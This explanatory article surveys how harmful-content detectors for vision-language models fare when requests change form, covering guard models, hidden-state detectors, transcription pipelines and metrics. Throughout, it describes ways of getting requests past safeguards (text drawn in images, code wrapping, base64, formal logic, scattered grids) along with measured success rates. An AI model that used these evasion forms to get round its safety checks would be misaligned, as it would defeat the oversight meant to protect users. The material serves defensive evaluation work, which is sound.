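# How well harmful-content detectors for vision-language models hold up when the type of input changes

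## What do these detectors do, and what counts as a change of input type?

A vision-language model (VLM) is an AI model that takes images and text as input and produces text. People use VLMs to ask about photographs, read receipts and work through scanned documents, but some people ask them for help with things that would hurt others. Companies that run VLMs therefore put detectors beside or inside them to flag a harmful request before the model answers it, or a harmful answer while the model is still writing it. Developers fit a detector to examples, often typed English ones, and it can look close to perfect on new examples of the same sort. Detection often gets much worse when the same request arrives as words drawn in a picture, or when an engineer moves the detector to a different VLM.

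### How a picture becomes something a language model can read

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector (a long list of numbers) for each one. According to *Encoder-Free Multimodal LLMs Learn Implicit Encoders* (Harwath, Raj and colleagues, 2026), in most vision-language models an image encoder turns the picture into vectors, a small connector network converts these to the format of the token vectors, and the language model processes the image and text vectors as one sequence. In Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 VL, according to *A failure of Imagination* (2026), the vectors for patches of the picture are added to the context in the same way as those for any other token.

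*Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes how Gemma-3-4B, a small open model from Google, turns a picture into tokens. Its encoder divides a picture of 896 by 896 pixels into squares of 14 by 14 pixels, which makes a 64-by-64 grid of 4,096 patches. The model pools these into 256 image tokens and joins them to the text. A harmless request such as "How do I get a red wine stain out of a wool jumper?" takes roughly fifteen tokens when typed. Drawn in black letters on a white picture, it takes 256, the same number as a photograph.

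The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, 34 in Gemma-3-4B. Each layer recomputes the vector at every position, mixing in information from other positions, usually only earlier ones. The vector at one position after one layer is called a hidden state, and in this model it has 2,560 numbers. A picture with a typed line of fifteen tokens produces about 24 million numbers (271 positions × 34 layers × 2,560) before the model starts its answer. Detectors that work from hidden states tend to use a small part of these numbers. *SALLIE* (Azov, Rivlin and Shtar, 2026), for instance, uses only the last position, which can draw on all the text and image tokens before it.

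VLMs differ at each of these steps. The connector in *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) merges each 2-by-2 block of image features into one token, and the model also feeds features from three depths of the encoder directly into the hidden states of the language model's first three layers. Most models in Google's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) cap each image at between 70 and 1,120 tokens, depending on the setting. The 12B model has no encoder and instead uses a single matrix multiplication to turn patches of 48 by 48 pixels into token vectors. Harwath and colleagues found that its early layers do the job of an encoder. The hidden states at the image positions barely change with the accompanying text until layer 12 of 48, so a detector that read those positions in those layers would get little information about harm that comes from the combination of image and text.

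Resolution and cropping settings can also affect whether a model can read the text in a given picture. Google's *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) states that the fixed 896-pixel input can make text in large or oddly shaped pictures unreadable, and describes an optional cropping step as the remedy.

### The families of detector

*SoK* (2025), a survey of prompt security, sorts detection methods by whether they examine the model's input, output or internal state. Work on VLMs adds methods that span these categories by comparing several inputs or answers.

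A guard model is a separate classifier, often itself a language model, that labels a request or an answer as safe or unsafe. Meta's Llama Guard series is an example. A guard doesn't need access to the VLM's internals, so an operator can put one in front of any VLM, including closed ones. However, running a second model takes extra time and money. *Blind, Not Weak* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also points out that a guard classifies the surface form of what it receives. A text-only guard gets no information from a picture.

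A hidden-state detector is a small classifier that reads the hidden states of the VLM it protects (the backbone). The VLM computes those states anyway, so the detector adds little computation, but the operator needs access to the model's internals. *HiddenDetect* (Jiang, Gao et al., 2025) starts from words that a VLM typically uses to refuse, such as "sorry" and "cannot". For each new request, it converts the hidden state at the last position in every layer into scores over the model's vocabulary and measures how closely those scores match the refusal words. It adds up the results over the range of layers that separated a handful of harmful and harmless examples better than the final layer did, and flags the request if the sum passes a threshold. Other methods instead train a small neural network on the hidden states, as *OMNIGUARD* (Verma, Hines et al., 2025) does for text, images and audio.

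Consistency checks compare several views of one request, or several answers to it. JailGuard, as Azov and colleagues describe it, creates variants of the input and compares the VLM's answers to them. This method also works without access to the model's internals, but it needs several model calls for every request.

An output monitor scores the model's answer. Many services now stream the answer as the model writes it, so a verdict at the end comes after the user has seen the text. Alibaba's *PGuard* (2026) instead scores the answer token by token. It uses the backbone's hidden states and also scores requests, so the detector families overlap.

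### Four changes that are easy to confuse

A distribution shift occurs when the data a classifier receives in use follow a different distribution from its training data, written as P(train) ≠ P(test) in *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (2023). In one kind, called covariate shift, the distribution of inputs changes but the rule that connects an input to its label stays the same. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) gives the example of a cat-and-dog classifier that trains on photos and then has to label cartoons. *TableShift* notes that real shifts nearly always combine covariate shift, in unknown proportions, with changes in how common each label is and in the rule itself.

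With VLM detectors, "it generalises" can refer to at least four different changes, and a method can survive one and fail at another.

A modality shift changes the form of a request but keeps its meaning. The wine-stain question can be typed as plain text or in an encoding such as base64, which writes data as a string of letters, digits and a few symbols. It can also be a typographic image, which is a picture whose main content is readable text. An encoded image, such as a QR code or a picture of the base64 string, contains text that must be decoded before its meaning is clear. Since every version is the same harmless question about cleaning a jumper, a good detector should let them all through, just as it should flag every version of a harmful question.

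A photograph of the stained jumper with the typed words "How do I get this out?" is a slightly different case, because the question depends on both the image and the text. Verma and colleagues use separate benchmarks for different kinds of input. Some put harmful text inside the image, where it may be upright, rotated, mirrored or encoded in base64. Others pair an image with openly harmful text, or with text that looks harmless on its own. It also matters whether a type of input is entirely new to the detector or only rare in its training data, which *WILDS* (2020), a benchmark for distribution shift, treats as separate problems.

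The kind of attack can also change while the input remains typed text. Somebody can ask the stain question plainly, wrap it in a role-play between two characters, or bury it in a long story. A detector trained only on plain questions may fail on the role-play, even though no image is involved. *Rethinking Jailbreak Detection of Large Vision Language Models with Representational Contrastive Scoring* (Hua, Li and colleagues, 2026) and *From "Sure" to "Sorry"* (Gan and colleagues, 2026) both test hidden-state detectors on attack types that were absent from training. Good results on these tests do not show how well the detectors work when the modality changes.

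Changing the backbone leaves the request the same but changes the numbers that a hidden-state detector takes as input. The old classifier often won't run on the new backbone because the hidden states differ in size, with 2,560 numbers in Gemma-3-4B and 3,072 in Microsoft's Phi-3.5-vision. Qwen3-VL-4B also has 2,560, according to *Where Vision Becomes Text* (2026), so a classifier fitted to Gemma would run there. But its verdicts would be more or less arbitrary, because the 700th number in one model has no particular relation to the 700th in the other. Azov and colleagues therefore build a new set of reference examples for each backbone and hope to carry over only the method. A guard model that screens requests doesn't have this problem, because its input is the request itself.

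People forget that benign traffic can change too. A detector tuned on short general-knowledge questions may start raising false alarms once its users upload invoices, screenshots and QR codes from restaurant menus, even if attackers do nothing new. A question about stains that is ordinary when typed may resemble nothing in the benign training data when it is sent as a QR code.

In practice these changes tend to occur together. If researchers fit a detector to typed requests from one dataset and test it on image attacks from another, the drop they measure combines the effects of the new form, new attacks and new benign data. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, shows how much a change of dataset can lower performance even when no images are involved. Fomin trained simple classifiers on language models' hidden states, using 18 text datasets. On Llama-3.1-8B they reached an AUROC (a measure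 of ranking where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guesswork) of 0.996 when the test examples came from the same datasets as the training examples, and 0.912 when Fomin held each dataset out of training in turn. Part of the reason is that the hidden states contain information about a prompt's source, which a separate classifier identified with up to 96.6% accuracy. Eleven of the datasets were entirely harmful or entirely harmless, so a classifier could label their prompts correctly by recognising the source alone. A drop of about 0.08 between a typed benchmark and an image benchmark may therefore come entirely from the change of dataset.

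### Counting hits and false alarms

Suppose a detector screens 1,000 requests, 100 of them harmful.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Benign | 45 | 855 | 900 |

Recall is the share of harmful requests that the detector flags, and the false positive rate is the share of benign requests that it wrongly flags. For a detector that flags 80 of 100 harmful requests and 45 of 900 benign ones, recall is 80% and the false positive rate is 5%. Precision is the share of flags that are correct, in this case 80 of 125, or 64%. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which is 2 × 80 / (2 × 80 + 45 + 20), or 0.71.

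Precision and F1 depend on how common harmful requests are. If the same detector receives 10,000 requests, including the same 100 harmful ones, a 5% false positive rate means it wrongly flags 495. Precision drops to 14% and F1 to 0.24, though the detector is no worse. F1 is therefore a poor measure for comparing input types. With Qwen3.5-9B as the backbone, PGuard averages an F1 of 0.836 on text requests and 0.741 on multimodal ones, but some of that gap may come from the make-up of the benchmarks. Comparing detectors on the same benchmarks is safer. On the multimodal ones, HiddenDetect scores 0.638 and Llama Guard 4 scores 0.474.

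All these figures also depend on the threshold. A detector scores each request, and the operator chooses the score above which to flag it. A lower threshold catches more harmful requests and usually raises more false alarms. Threshold calibration means making this choice with labelled validation data. Azov and colleagues chose thresholds that kept the false positive rate within 0.1% on their validation data. On the test data, their fully calibrated detector for Phi-3.5 wrongly flagged 0.5% of benign text. They say the limit guides the choice of threshold, but the false positive rate isn't guaranteed to stay within it once the distribution shifts.

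AUROC, which does not depend on a threshold, is the chance that a random harmful request gets a higher score than a random benign one. With LLaVA as the backbone, Jiang and colleagues report an AUROC for HiddenDetect of 0.976 on a text benchmark, FigTxt, and 0.846 on an image benchmark, FigImg. With Qwen-VL, these fall to 0.866 and 0.764, so AUROC varies with both the benchmark and the backbone. But the LLaVA version reaches 0.997 on MM-SafetyBench, another image benchmark, which is higher than on either text benchmark, so images are not always harder.

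A detector can also fail on a new input type without its AUROC falling. If every typographic image, harmful or benign, gets the same amount added to its score, the ranking among those images and their AUROC stay the same, but a threshold set on typed text may now flag all of them, including the wine-stain picture. PGuard uses separate thresholds for text-only and image-text inputs, which would help with this kind of problem.

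### Mismatched generalisation

A common explanation for such failures comes from *Jailbroken* (2023), a study by Wei and colleagues of chatbots including GPT-4 and Claude v1.3. They argued that safety training sometimes fails to generalise to a domain where the model has capabilities. They called this mismatched generalisation, as distinct from competing objectives, where a model's capabilities conflict with its safety goals. Verma and colleagues suggest that the mismatch might arise because pretraining data are often more diverse than the data available for safety training. Qwen3-VL's training, for example, included 30 million samples for reading text in real-world images, plus roughly 30 million synthetic ones in further languages. Safety data would have to cover the same kinds of images and languages to keep up.

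The idea also applies to detectors, but differently for each family. A guard model has its own abilities, so it can miss harmful content in any form that the VLM can read and the guard cannot. Wei and colleagues called for parity, meaning safety mechanisms as sophisticated as the model they protect. A hidden-state detector starts out closer to parity because it works from the VLM's own processing of the picture. But its small classifier learned from particular examples, and if those were all typed text, it may fail on the hidden states that a picture produces, even when the VLM has understood the picture.

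Mismatched generalisation only covers inputs that the VLM can interpret. If the letters in a picture are too blurred to read, or the VLM cannot decode a QR code itself or with a tool, then a detector that lets the picture through has not missed a request that the VLM could act on.

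## Why do guard models miss a request shown as an image, and does transcribing it help?

A guard model that receives only typed text can't detect a request that appears only in an image. A guard that does receive images may have been trained on photographs of weapons and injuries but rarely on images of text. A guard can also receive the full request and still miss it because it is written as program code or in logical notation.

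Transcribing the image before the guard runs works very well when the guard would otherwise not receive the image. It helps much less in other cases, and it causes some guards to block a large share of harmless requests.

### How a guard learns and what it receives

*Llama Guard 3 Vision* (Chi, Karn and colleagues, 2024) describes a guard that Meta built for conversations that include pictures. Meta fine-tuned an existing VLM with 11 billion parameters to write verdicts. Each input to the guard has four parts: a numbered list of 13 hazards, such as violent crime and self-harm; an instruction to judge either the user's message or the assistant's answer; the conversation with its picture; and the format for the verdict. The guard writes "safe", or "unsafe" and a list of the hazards involved.

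The guard learned to judge requests from 22,500 prompts with pictures, and to judge answers from 40,034 examples that each included the request and picture behind the answer. People or a larger Llama model labeled the data. Some of the examples were typed ones from an earlier text-only guard, to which Chi and colleagues attached a dummy image. All the evidence of harm in those examples was in the typed words, so the guard could ignore the picture without missing anything.

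On Meta's internal test, its guard received both the picture and the words of each request. It caught 62.3% of harmful requests and wrongly flagged 5.2% of benign ones. When it judged answers instead, it caught 91.6% of harmful ones and wrongly flagged 1.6% of benign ones. Chi and colleagues attribute the difference to ambiguity in the requests. If a user asks "how do I buy this" under a picture of several objects, the verdict depends on which object the user means. GPT-4o, which they prompted to do the same job, caught 84.3% of the harmful requests but wrongly flagged 48.5% of the benign ones.

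LlavaGuard instead takes a picture and a written policy and returns a rating, a category and a short rationale, which is useful for cleaning image datasets or checking the output of image generators. To build the dataset for *LlavaGuard*, Helff, Friedrich and colleagues (2024) started with a research collection of images with moral and social content, then added pictures from web searches until every category had at least 100. The categories include nudity, weapons, animal cruelty and disasters. Some of the 5,466 samples come with an altered policy that permits a category, so that the guard learns to change its verdict with the policy. Helff and colleagues argue that Llama Guard 3 Vision, which was trained on conversations, isn't good enough at moderating images.

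GuardReasoner-VL writes out its reasoning before it gives a verdict. Liu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) trained it on 123,000 samples of text, pictures and text-picture pairs, first by imitation of worked examples and then with reinforcement learning.

All three guards have successors. Meta has released Llama Guard 4, which also accepts images. According to *The Boy Who Cried Wolf* (2026), LlavaGuard has reached version 1.2, and a related guard, QwenGuard, uses Qwen2.5-VL. *GuardReasoner-Omni* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) added video and audio and increased the training data to 181,000 samples. But text-only guards are still used. The baselines in *Multi2AV-Safety* (2026) include Qwen3Guard and YuFeng-XGuard, which take only text, as well as NVIDIA's Nemotron-3.5-Content-Safety, SingGuard and Shieldstral, which take text and images.

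### Three reasons for a miss

A text-only guard doesn't receive the picture, so it misses a request that appears only as an image. Zhang and colleagues showed this by accident when they drew harmless but risky-sounding requests as pictures. At first, their software also left the typed request in the text field, and a text-only guard blocked 74% of these inputs. After they removed the typed copy, it blocked 0%.

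Even a guard that receives the picture may not treat the writing in it as a request. A line of black text on a white background contains no weapon, wound or nudity, and LlavaGuard's training data suggests that it is unlikely to flag such an image. This is only an inference, and guards built from VLMs can usually read to some extent.

GuardReasoner-VL offers a better test because it was trained on both text and images. With Qwen2.5-VL-7B as the VLM, it blocked 69% of the harmful requests that Zhang and colleagues had turned into images. Adding a transcript raised that rate by 17 percentage points, so the guard had presumably failed to read or use some of the text in the images.

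The remaining cause, placing the request inside a programming task, lowers detection even without images. Zhang and colleagues tested the same harmful requests in plain English and inside a programming task. The guards blocked 97.4% of the plain versions and 43.4% of the code-wrapped ones, and the drop was statistically significant for four of the five guards. The exception was LlamaGuard-3, Meta's text-only guard, which blocked 94% of both versions. However, it also blocked 61% of harmless requests when they were wrapped in code, up from 10% when they weren't. It seems to treat the wrapping itself as a sign of harm, which would inconvenience programmers.

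Other encodings have similar effects. WildGuard, a text-only guard from the Allen Institute for AI, blocked 54% of harmful requests in set-theory notation, 29% in formal logic, 20% in classical Chinese and none in base64. The base64 result matters less because Qwen2.5-VL could not decode base64 either, and even without a guard only 1% of those requests succeeded.

### Answering without the picture

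Gou, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Eyes Closed, Safety On*, used the picture-to-text idea without a separate guard. They first tested five VLMs on VLSafe, a set of 1,110 harmful typed questions with harmless pictures. Four gave harmless answers only about 20% of the time. Without the pictures, all five did so almost every time. Evidently, the language models inside these VLMs had kept their safety training, but adding a picture interfered with it.

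Their method, ECSO, has four steps:

1. The VLM answers the request as usual.
2. The same VLM judges whether its answer is harmful. If it isn't, the user gets the answer.
3. Otherwise, the VLM writes a caption of the picture with the user's question in mind.
4. It answers again from the question and the caption alone, with an instruction to be harmless and ethical.

The second step works because VLMs are better at recognising a harmful answer than at avoiding one. LLaVA-1.5-7B correctly judged more than 95% of a set of 500 safe and 500 unsafe answers.

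Gou and colleagues tested ECSO with the same VLM on eight of the 13 scenarios in MM-SafetyBench. ECSO raised the share of harmless answers from about 48% to 90.3% for pictures of text, and from 85.0% to 95.4% for generated pictures without text. (The paper's summary row gives 31.7% instead of 48%, but its eight category figures average 48.1%, which matches the 42.2-point gain in the same row.)

When the same questions were typed, 81.9% of the answers were harmless. ECSO did better than that even on pictures of text, which Gou and colleagues attribute to the extra instruction to answer safely. Part of the gain therefore comes from that instruction and would probably appear with typed requests too.

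### What a transcript adds

Zhang and colleagues instead use transcription to prepare the request for a guard. The VLM first transcribes all the text in the picture and adds a sentence about anything else it contains. It then restates the request in one or two plain sentences, without answering it. For the wine-stain picture, the transcript would be the question word for word, plus a note that the letters are black on a white background. The restatement might be "The user wants to remove a wine stain from a jumper." The guard screens the restatement, and if the restatement passes, the VLM answers the original input.

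The test used five guards and two VLMs, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and InternVL3-8B. Four of the guards (WildGuard, LlamaGuard-3, Qwen3Guard and ThinkGuard) take only text, while GuardReasoner-VL also takes pictures. The harmful requests covered 100 behaviours from HarmBench, a standard benchmark, each presented in eleven forms. Five were text encodings: set theory, formal logic, classical Chinese, base64 and code. The other six were pictures: a typographic list, a flowchart, faint text, partly covered text, a key phrase, and a grid that scatters the request among unrelated items.

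The benign requests came from OR-Bench-Hard, a collection of harmless requests that sound harmful. Guards block far more of these requests than they would in ordinary traffic, so the false-alarm figures below are useful for comparing setups but are a poor estimate of how often a real service would refuse a harmless request.

A blocked request always gets the same fixed refusal, so the researchers could count a guard's blocks exactly. Using the six picture forms, they compared five setups:

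1. the guard alone
2. the guard with the raw transcript
3. the guard with a reworded transcript that the VLM had not decoded
4. the guard with the restated request
5. the guard with the restated request and a second screening of the text before restatement

With WildGuard and Qwen2.5-VL, the raw transcript raised the block rate on harmful pictures from 9% to 92%. Rewording the transcript lowered the rate to 42%. Restating the request then raised it to 69%, and the second screening added 26 points. The table gives the changes for all five guards, in percentage points. The last row shows the rise in blocked benign pictures when the guard gets the raw transcript.

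| Change in block rate | WildGuard | Qwen3Guard | LlamaGuard-3 | ThinkGuard | GuardReasoner-VL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding the raw transcript | +84 | +80 | +70 | +69 | +17 |
| Rewording it | −51 | −45 | −47 | −43 | −42 |
| Restating the request instead | +27 | +26 | +27 | +27 | +25 |
| Screening the earlier text as well | +26 | +21 | +25 | +23 | +21 |
| Benign cost of the raw transcript | +69 | +70 | +9 | +26 | +28 |

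The four text-only guards gained 69 to 84 points from the transcript, while GuardReasoner-VL, which already received the picture, gained 17. If transcripts simply made every guard stricter, GuardReasoner-VL should have gained about as much as the others, as it did from the restatement. So when a request is shown as a picture of plain writing, a text-only guard misses it mostly because it doesn't receive the words, and usually recognises it once it does.

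WildGuard's starting rate of 9% is an average across six picture forms. WildGuard blocked none of the requests in five of them and 52% in the key-phrase form, which leaves some of the request in the typed text. Zhang and colleagues summarise the improvement as a rise from zero to between 67% and 90%. That range leaves out the scattered grid, where WildGuard reached only 29% with the restated request.

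Rewording does so much damage because it loses the request's own words. On average, the transcript kept 79.6% of the content words in the original request, the restatement 39.6% and the reworded transcript 25.0%. For pictures, it may be better to skip the restatement. In a separate comparison with WildGuard, skipping it lowered the average success rate of harmful requests across five picture forms from 12.0% to 2.4%, but the system then refused 76% of the benign pictures instead of 57%. Restating a risky-sounding request makes it sound milder, which helps both harmless and harmful requests get through.

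The results on InternVL3 support the main finding but not the whole breakdown. The transcript again raised LlamaGuard-3's block rate by 70 points, and it raised GuardReasoner-VL's by 16. But InternVL3 tended to copy the text in a picture word for word when asked to reword it, so comparing rewording with restating doesn't work for this model.

The quality of a transcript also depends on the VLM that writes it. InternVL3's restatements preserved the original request for 83.2% of pictures, compared with 60.8% for Qwen2.5-VL. Both did badly on the text encodings, with 13.2% for InternVL3 and 18.6% for Qwen2.5-VL.

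### Why the false alarms differ so much

The transcript increased blocking of harmful pictures by at least 70 points for LlamaGuard-3, WildGuard and Qwen3Guard. It also increased blocking of benign pictures, by 9 points for LlamaGuard-3 and about 70 for the other two. An operator who read only the detection results would probably pick WildGuard, which might be a poor choice because it blocks so many more benign pictures when given the transcript.

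Much of this overblocking occurred even without transcription. With WildGuard alone, the system refused 79% of the benign requests as typed text but only 17% as pictures. With transcription and restatement, it refused 68% of the typed requests and 57% of the pictures. Without transcription, WildGuard never received the requests shown as pictures, which kept the refusal rate for benign pictures low but also let harmful ones through.

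This suggests that developers can do a simple check before adding transcription to an existing guard, by running the guard on typed versions of the benign requests that users send as pictures. If it blocks many of them, it will probably block many of the transcripts too.

### Screening the text twice

In the fifth setup, which Zhang and colleagues call reguarding, the guard screens the request both before and after it is restated. The earlier version is whatever the user typed plus the transcript of any picture. The system blocks the request if the guard flags either version.

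Giving the guard both the transcript and the restatement helps most when the restatement leaves out part of the request. WildGuard alone blocked none of the scattered-grid requests. It blocked 29% with the restatement and 84% with both texts, because the transcript still contained the missing parts.

Requests wrapped in code are harder to catch. WildGuard blocked 28% of them alone, 27% with the restatement and 45% with both texts. A transcript could not add anything because the guard already had the whole input. The restatement tended to describe the programming task and leave out its purpose.

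LlamaGuard-3 did worse on restated requests. On the two VLMs, it blocked 94% and 92% of raw code-wrapped requests, but only 21% and 12% of the restated ones. Screening the text from before the restatement as well lets the guard check the version it blocked more often.

Blocking a request only when the guard flags both texts is more lenient than screening the restatement alone, because it can only block requests that screening the restatement alone would also block. In one run with WildGuard, harmful requests succeeded for 76% of behaviours when a block needed both flags, 61% when only the restatement was screened, and 38% when either flag was enough.

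### Counting success across eleven forms

Those last three percentages use a stricter measure than the average success rate. Someone who wants a harmful answer can try several forms of a request and needs only one to work. Zhang and colleagues therefore count a behaviour as broken if any of the eleven forms succeeds:

best-of-suite success = (1 / |B|) × Σ_b max_a s(a, b)

Here B is the set of behaviours, and s(a, b) is 1 if form a gets a harmful answer for behaviour b and 0 otherwise. For each behaviour, the maximum over a is 1 if at least one form gets a harmful answer.

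Suppose there are five harmful requests, each presented as code, as a picture and in logical notation. The code version gets a harmful answer only for request 1, the picture only for request 2 and the logical notation only for request 3. Each form succeeds 20% of the time, so the average is also 20%. But a person who tries all three forms gets harmful answers to three of the five requests, or 60%. If all three forms had worked only for request 1, both figures would be 20%.

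With no guard, the best-of-suite attack success rate was 89% on Qwen2.5-VL and 94% on InternVL3. The best guard alone reduced these rates to 66% and 82%. With the same guards, attack success averaged over the eleven forms was 17% to 20%, about a quarter of the best-of-suite rates, so the average makes the guards look much more effective.

The two measures can move in opposite directions. SemanticSmooth is a defence that paraphrases a request several times and returns an answer the majority agrees with. With ten paraphrases instead of five, its average success rate fell from 23.5% to 22.0%. Its best-of-suite success rose from 81% to 83%, though a difference that small could be chance.

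The measure suits a determined attacker who can keep trying without losing their account, but it overstates the risk from someone who tries one form and gives up. Adding a form can raise the figure but never lower it, so results from tests with different numbers of forms aren't comparable.

ECSO does badly by this measure. When Zhang and colleagues ran it on their own suite, best-of-suite success was 86% on Qwen2.5-VL and 95% on InternVL3, almost the same as with no defence. This is consistent with Gou and colleagues' results on pictures of text, because ECSO has no step for typed encodings and doesn't decode anything it finds in a picture, so requests in other forms can still get through. It also took about 3.3 times as long as a guard alone in matched tests, compared with 1.9 times for transcription and restatement.

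### The trade-off between safety and refusals

For each guard on Qwen2.5-VL, the table gives best-of-suite success followed by over-refusal, the share of benign requests that the whole system refuses. Lower is better for both. With no guard, the figures are 89% and 26%.

| Guard | Guard alone | With transcription and restatement | With the second screening |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 77% / 48% | 68% / 62% | 43% / 83% |
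| Qwen3Guard | 75% / 49% | 68% / 62% | 50% / 83% |
| GuardReasoner-VL | 84% / 65% | 71% / 59% | 63% / 85% |
| LlamaGuard-3 | 66% / 29% | 78% / 33% | 49% / 36% |
| ThinkGuard | 79% / 44% | 81% / 47% | 58% / 62% |

Across five guards, two VLMs and three setups, none of the 30 configurations got attack success down to 40%, even when over-refusal exceeded 70%. The lowest rate was 43%, from a WildGuard configuration that refused five in six benign test requests. Zhang and colleagues describe the 40% line as a way to state the gap they observed, and did not set it in advance.

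LlamaGuard-3 with the second screening looks like the best trade-off in the table. Compared with using no guard, it cuts best-of-suite success from 89% to 49% and raises over-refusal by about ten points. Zhang and colleagues call it unsafe, which is fair if the harm is severe and attackers are persistent. It may still be worth using for a service with milder risks.

The same setup works less well on InternVL3, with 61% success and 64% over-refusal. Most of those refusals come from the VLM itself, which refused 60% of the benign requests without a guard.

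Zhang and colleagues varied each guard's threshold over its full range, without transcription, and found no setting that avoided the trade-off between blocking attacks and over-refusing. With over-refusal capped at 35%, four of the five guards could meet the cap only by blocking nothing. The fifth, LlamaGuard-3, could reduce the attack success rate to 57%. When the cap was raised to 60%, the lowest attack success rate for any guard was still 56%.

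The wording of the transcription and restatement instructions mattered more. One paraphrase cut success from 45% to 28% on the nine forms in that test, but raised over-refusal from 63.5% to 78.5%. The guard blocked 13 points more harmful requests and 23 points more benign ones, so the new wording mainly made it stricter.

### How much depends on one encoding

The statistical case for the second screening depends heavily on code-wrapped requests. Zhang and colleagues made 20 comparisons of best-of-suite success, two for each pair of guard and VLM. Because some of these comparisons could look significant by chance, they required a p-value below 0.0025 (0.05 / 20). By that standard, transcription and restatement made no significant difference in any of the ten pairs, and the second screening helped in eight.

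Leaving out the code-wrapped form reversed the pattern. Transcription and restatement then helped significantly in nine of the ten pairs, and the second screening in two. Leaving out any other form changed neither count by more than two. Averaged over the ten pairs, the success rate of code-wrapped requests rose from 36% to 52% with restatement, then fell to 32% with the second screening. This one form could hide improvements in the others because a behaviour counts as broken if any form works.

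The results are better for pictures alone. On four picture forms that the researchers added after fixing their instructions, transcription and restatement passed the same significance test in eight of the ten pairs. So transcription helps against requests in pictures, but an attacker who can type may switch to code, where it doesn't help.

Individual figures warrant caution for other reasons too. With 100 behaviours, each success rate has a margin of error of 8 to 10 points, and repeating the whole experiment moved some rates by up to 10 points. GPT-5-mini judged whether answers were harmful. Its judgements agreed only moderately well with human labels (a kappa of 0.68, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would give). The model that wrote the classical Chinese versions refused to translate 26 of the 100 requests, which made that form look weaker than it is.

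The broad pattern held on another 100 behaviours that were not used in the design. But both VLMs are small by current standards, all five guards are open models, and the benign requests come from a single benchmark. Zhang and colleagues did not test hidden-state detectors or monitors that check the VLM's answer.

Adding SemanticSmooth to WildGuard cut best-of-suite success to 30%, from 43% for the best of the 30 configurations, but over-refusal stayed at about 84%. In this setup, WildGuard ran first with both screenings, and SemanticSmooth answered whatever got through. SemanticSmooth works well on code-wrapped requests, where transcription is weak. Without any guard, it cut their success on Qwen2.5-VL from 59% to 2%, but the success of scattered grids rose from 34% to 51%.

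The test used only one guard and one VLM, and its p-value of 0.04 is not corrected for multiple comparisons. The method also takes about five extra VLM calls for every request the guard lets through.

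## How can one detector read both text and images from inside the model?

When a VLM processes a picture, its hidden states contain whatever information it extracted. A hidden-state detector uses those states directly, so the picture doesn't have to be transcribed first. HiddenDetect measures how closely the hidden states align with refusal words. OMNIGUARD trains a small classifier on the hidden states of a single layer where pictures and their captions have similar vectors.

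### Why a signal may exist before the first word

A VLM writes its answer one token at a time. It computes the first token from the final layer's hidden state at the last position of the request. If the model is about to refuse, that hidden state must already contain the information that leads to the refusal. Earlier layers have to compute this information from the request, so a detector may be able to find it before the model writes anything.

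Research on language models supports this. According to Azov and colleagues, researchers have linked refusals to particular directions in the hidden states and found that harmful and harmless instructions become distinguishable in the middle layers.

Recognising harm is different from preparing to refuse. A detector that looked only for a final decision to refuse would miss the requests that matter most, which are the ones the VLM answers harmfully. A detector that reads the middle layers could still catch these requests if those layers represent the harm even when the model goes on to answer.

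Jiang and colleagues found a pattern like this in LLaVA-1.6-7B, using harmful typographic images and ordinary benign ones. The difference between the two groups in the model's leaning towards refusal was largest at layers 22 to 24. In the final layer, the model leaned towards refusal less for many of the harmful requests than for the benign ones.

### HiddenDetect step by step

The method starts with a list of words related to refusal. To build it, Jiang and colleagues gave the VLM harmful requests with pictures and collected the words that kept appearing in its refusals. They then looked at the five tokens that scored highest at each layer for the last position, added any related to refusal to the list, and repeated this until they found few new ones.

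Their final list has 20 tokens. Some are apologies, such as "sorry" and "unfortunately", but others are words for danger or crime, such as "deadly" and "illegal". "Cannot", one of their examples of a typical refusal word, isn't on it. The refusal vector r has one entry for every token in the model's vocabulary, with 1 for the tokens on the list and 0 for the rest.

To compare a hidden state with this vector, HiddenDetect needs both in the same format. Every language model has an unembedding matrix, which turns the final hidden state into a score for each token in the vocabulary. HiddenDetect applies this matrix after every layer, which gives a rough idea of what the model would write if it stopped there. The score for layer l is

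F_l = cos(h_l W, r)

where h_l is the hidden state at the last position and W is the unembedding matrix. Cosine similarity (cos) is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

A diagram in Jiang and colleagues' paper gives example scores at five layers for a harmful and a harmless request:

| | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Layer 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
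| Harmful | −0.001 | 0.010 | 0.015 | 0.020 | 0.014 |
| Harmless | −0.002 | 0.005 | 0.006 | 0.007 | 0.006 |
| Difference | 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.009 | 0.013 | 0.008 |

The scores are tiny because only 20 entries in the refusal vector aren't zero.

To choose the layers, Jiang and colleagues averaged the scores of six harmful examples and six harmless ones separately at each layer, then took the difference between the two averages. They found the layers where this difference was greater than at the final layer, and kept the whole range from the first of these to the last. If the model had only the five layers in the table, and these two requests were the whole sample, the final layer's difference would be 0.008 and HiddenDetect would keep layers 3 and 4. In LLaVA-1.6-7B, it kept layers 16 to 29.

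HiddenDetect scores a new request by adding up F_l over the chosen layers with the trapezoid rule, which gives the two end layers half weight. In the example, the harmful request scores (0.015 + 0.020) / 2 = 0.0175 and the harmless one scores 0.0065, so a threshold of 0.01 would separate them.

### How much the choice of layers matters

The choice of layers matters most for typographic images. On FigImg, which contains harmful requests as pictures of text, the AUROC was 0.830 with the chosen layers, 0.640 with all layers, and 0.502, about chance, without the chosen layers. On typed requests from the same source, the corresponding figures were 0.925, 0.861 and 0.630.

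Jiang and colleagues also tested whether these layers affect what the model does. They multiplied the weights of LLaVA's layers 16 to 29 by 1.1 and gave the model harmless requests that contained alarming words. The number it refused rose from 33 to 47. This suggests that the layers contribute to refusals, but the researchers did not scale other layers for comparison, so part of the rise could come from disturbing the model in general.

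Jiang and colleagues call the method training-free because it changes no weights, but it still depends on those 12 labelled examples. Four of the six harmful examples had pictures, and three of those pictures contained written words that were part of the request. The harmless pictures included fruit, a painting and an equation, but no written request. Typographic images were therefore not a completely new type of input when HiddenDetect was tested on them.

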